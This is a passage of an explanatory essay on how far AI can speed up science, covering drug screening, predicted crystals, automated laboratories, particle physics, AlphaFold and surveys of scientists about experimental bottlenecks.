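| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |

When the correlation between test scores and actual quality is 0.5, screening ten times as many molecules raises the quality of the top-scoring molecule from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising the correlation to 0.6 does the same without any extra screening. The top score rises slowly because outstanding molecules are rare. Repeating each test doesn't solve this, since it makes the scores more consistent but not more relevant. If mice don't get the human form of a disease, testing a drug on a thousand mice measures its effect in mice very precisely but doesn't show whether it treats the disease in people.

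Better theory is more useful here than additional tests. A laboratory model of a disease predicts well when it shares the causes of the human disease, and building one takes some understanding of those causes. A superintelligence might improve that understanding a great deal. But it would still need results from patients to check how well its new model predicted, and few drug candidates are ever tested in patients.

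Human genetics can sometimes show, without a trial, roughly what a drug that blocks a protein would do, because some people are born with a weak version of that protein. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. People had to collect the genetic data first, but a more capable analyst could probably learn more from the same data.

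Scannell and Bosley suspect that the most predictive disease models fall out of use because they lead to good treatments. Researchers then have little reason to keep studying those diseases and are left with the ones whose models predict badly. This is a hypothesis, since nobody has measured how well most models' results correlate with outcomes in patients. Stricter regulation and competition from good older drugs probably also raised drug development costs.

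### Predicted crystals and real ones

Materials scientists don't need clinical trials, but they too have far more candidates than experimental results. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. "Stable" here means that no combination of known materials made of the same elements has lower energy, so the crystal shouldn't break down into them. The calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the crystal or what it would be good for.

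Other laboratories had already made 736 of GNoME's crystals, about one in 500 of the stable ones. This is decent evidence that the predictions are often right, but those laboratories weren't following GNoME's suggestions. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted crystals contained rare radioactive elements, which made them impractical for products.

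A similar dispute concerns materials for capturing carbon dioxide. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech calculated how strongly carbon dioxide and water stick to thousands of metal–organic frameworks, which are crystals full of tiny holes, and picked out some that might capture carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Other chemists doubted that the selected materials would work. The structures used in such calculations are often wrong. Tom Woo's group at the University of Ottawa checked the main databases of these materials and found that, in most of them, over 40% of the structures had errors. A program searching for unusually strong binding could easily select materials that appear to bind strongly only because their structures are wrong.

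The most optimistic evidence about AI in materials research proved unreliable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials once they had AI. MIT later said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

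### What automated laboratories can do

Robots might solve a shortage of tests. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses AI to choose recipes for predicted materials, robots to mix and heat the powders, and more software to identify the products. In 2023 its team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't made anything new. They thought that roughly two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements had swapped places at random, a possibility left out of the predictions. The robots worked well, but the theory used to predict the targets and the software used to identify the products did not.

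Automated laboratories have been more successful at adjusting something that already works. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of producing protein without living cells. The system tested over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost by about 40%. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes other systems that choose their next experiment, including one for designing proteins and one for mixing battery electrolytes.

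In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that will let researchers elsewhere request a protein with a particular function. AI will design the protein and machines will make and test it. The plan is to produce over 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Anthropic has built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

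How fast these systems work depends on what they test. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, as saying that researchers can mostly automate some chemistry experiments, but that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Protein tests also suit robots because each is quick and the procedure barely changes.

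Automated laboratories can also record their failures. Chemists often leave failed reactions out of their papers, so an AI trained on every published paper would still have little data on what doesn't work. Ding cites a study in which a model learned from old laboratory records, including failures, and recommended conditions for growing crystals. The model's conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experienced chemists chose. The failed reactions were already in notebooks, so this gain required access to the records but no new experiments.

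### Particle physics still waits for machines

In particle physics, computing has improved much faster than experiments. The energy of proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider nearly doubled between 2010 and 2022, from 7 trillion to 13.6 trillion electronvolts. Over the same period, the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer increased more than 400-fold.

Better analysis can extract more information from the same collisions. In 2018 Alexander Radovic and colleagues estimated how much machine learning had helped in several studies of the Higgs boson. In one, it raised the expected strength of the signal from 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations. Since the strength of a signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, this had the same effect as collecting 85% more collisions. Most of the other gains were of a similar size.

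A factor of two would save years of data collection, but it is small compared with what extra thinking has done in mathematics. Choosing better which collisions to keep may help more, because the detectors discard well over 99% of them before anyone can do an analysis. A superintelligence might notice patterns in collisions that are discarded under the current selection rules. It couldn't find a particle too heavy for the collider to make, though, and the successor CERN has proposed wouldn't start until the 2040s. As DeBardeleben points out, accelerators have only so much beam time, however much thinking AI can do.

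### More laboratory work after AlphaFold

Even though AlphaFold predicts protein structures, laboratories that specialize in measuring them hired more biologists after its release, as Cavalli found in the study mentioned earlier. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more newly measured structures to the public archive, and that these structures were more likely to be unlike any already known. AlphaFold's users may already have been unusually productive. But a predicted structure also helps researchers interpret a confusing X-ray measurement, so it is plausible that the predictions made measurement easier and gave researchers time for more unusual proteins.

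Prediction also changes which measurements are worth making. Measuring the structure of another ordinary protein now adds very little. Antibody structures add more, because antibodies have flexible loops that vary enormously and that AI models predict less well. Ding notes that such loops are underrepresented in the training data, and that many antibody sequences come with no record of what the antibody binds to. Models can't learn which antibodies bind to which targets from sequences alone.

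AlphaFold has saved a lot of testing in protein design. BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, and between 10% and 100% of the designs tested work, depending on the target. Older methods often required testing thousands of designs. However, when BindCraft's developers used AlphaFold 3 to screen designs, a substantial share of those that passed didn't work.

### A growing backlog of ideas

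*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

Only 24% of the scientists named experiments and data collection as their main constraint, though this was the most common answer. Sina reports that the figure was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering, so even there most scientists thought something else held them back more. This is some evidence that experiments are not the bottleneck in every laboratory science.

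Checking an AI's answer in health and the life sciences often requires an experiment, while in mathematics and computer science it means reviewing a proof or code. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that health and life scientists spent a larger share of the time AI saved them on checking than scientists in other fields did. Across all fields, 46% of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its answers.

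On average, scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put about a fifth of that into running experiments and collecting data, which already took close to eight hours a week in many fields. Very roughly, then, AI may give them a sixth more time for experiments. This is a small version of the effect in Jones's model, where savings on thinking allow more of everything else.

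The survey has some weaknesses. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and that people aren't very good at estimating how much time they save. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the untested hypotheses. A longer backlog could mean that good ideas are going untested, or that AI is producing many mediocre ones.

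A laboratory can be better off with AI even if its backlog of untested ideas grows. Sina gives the example of a laboratory that used to have ten ideas a month and test eight. With AI it has 100 ideas and can test ten. If it could tell which ideas were best, those ten would be much better than the old eight. How much better depends on how accurately it can rank ideas before testing them, which is what Scannell and Bosley's correlation measures.

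AI doesn't yet seem very good at ranking hypotheses. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, without being told which came from the paper and which from AI. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Most of the AI's hypotheses have never been tested, so the scientists could be wrong too.

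### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, thinks four things will still be scarce when reasoning is easy to get: the selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to instruments and samples, the validation of claims against evidence, and institutional responsibility for deciding what to act on and for the result.

He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room to measure only two. If the agents were a thousand times faster, they would propose more compositions, but the instrument would still measure only two.

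DeBardeleben concedes that selection and validation are also forms of reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. But he argues that some inputs can't come from reasoning. No model has access to a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

That answer is convincing about physical access but less convincing about selection. If the agents could reliably pick the best two of the 10,000 compositions, two measurements would be enough. Better selection can greatly reduce the beam time a project needs, but accurate selection also depends on past measurements. DeBardeleben cites a system that kept generating concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts moved no further from its starting point, and it mostly found new links between ideas it already had. At some point an experiment would probably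 have been more informative than another round.

He also warns that projects can each look sensible while all resting on the same mistake, so laboratories should reserve some capacity for experiments that might prove the whole programme wrong.

The choices institutions make are a different kind of limit, because they slow the use of knowledge more than its discovery. The delay would be much shorter if a government let an AI run a laboratory or approve a drug. DeBardeleben thinks someone accountable should still make the important decisions, since an AI doesn't face consequences as a person or an agency does. Medicine also has a practical reason for caution, because a regulator would need enough trials to find out how often an AI's predictions were right before it could accept them in place of trials.
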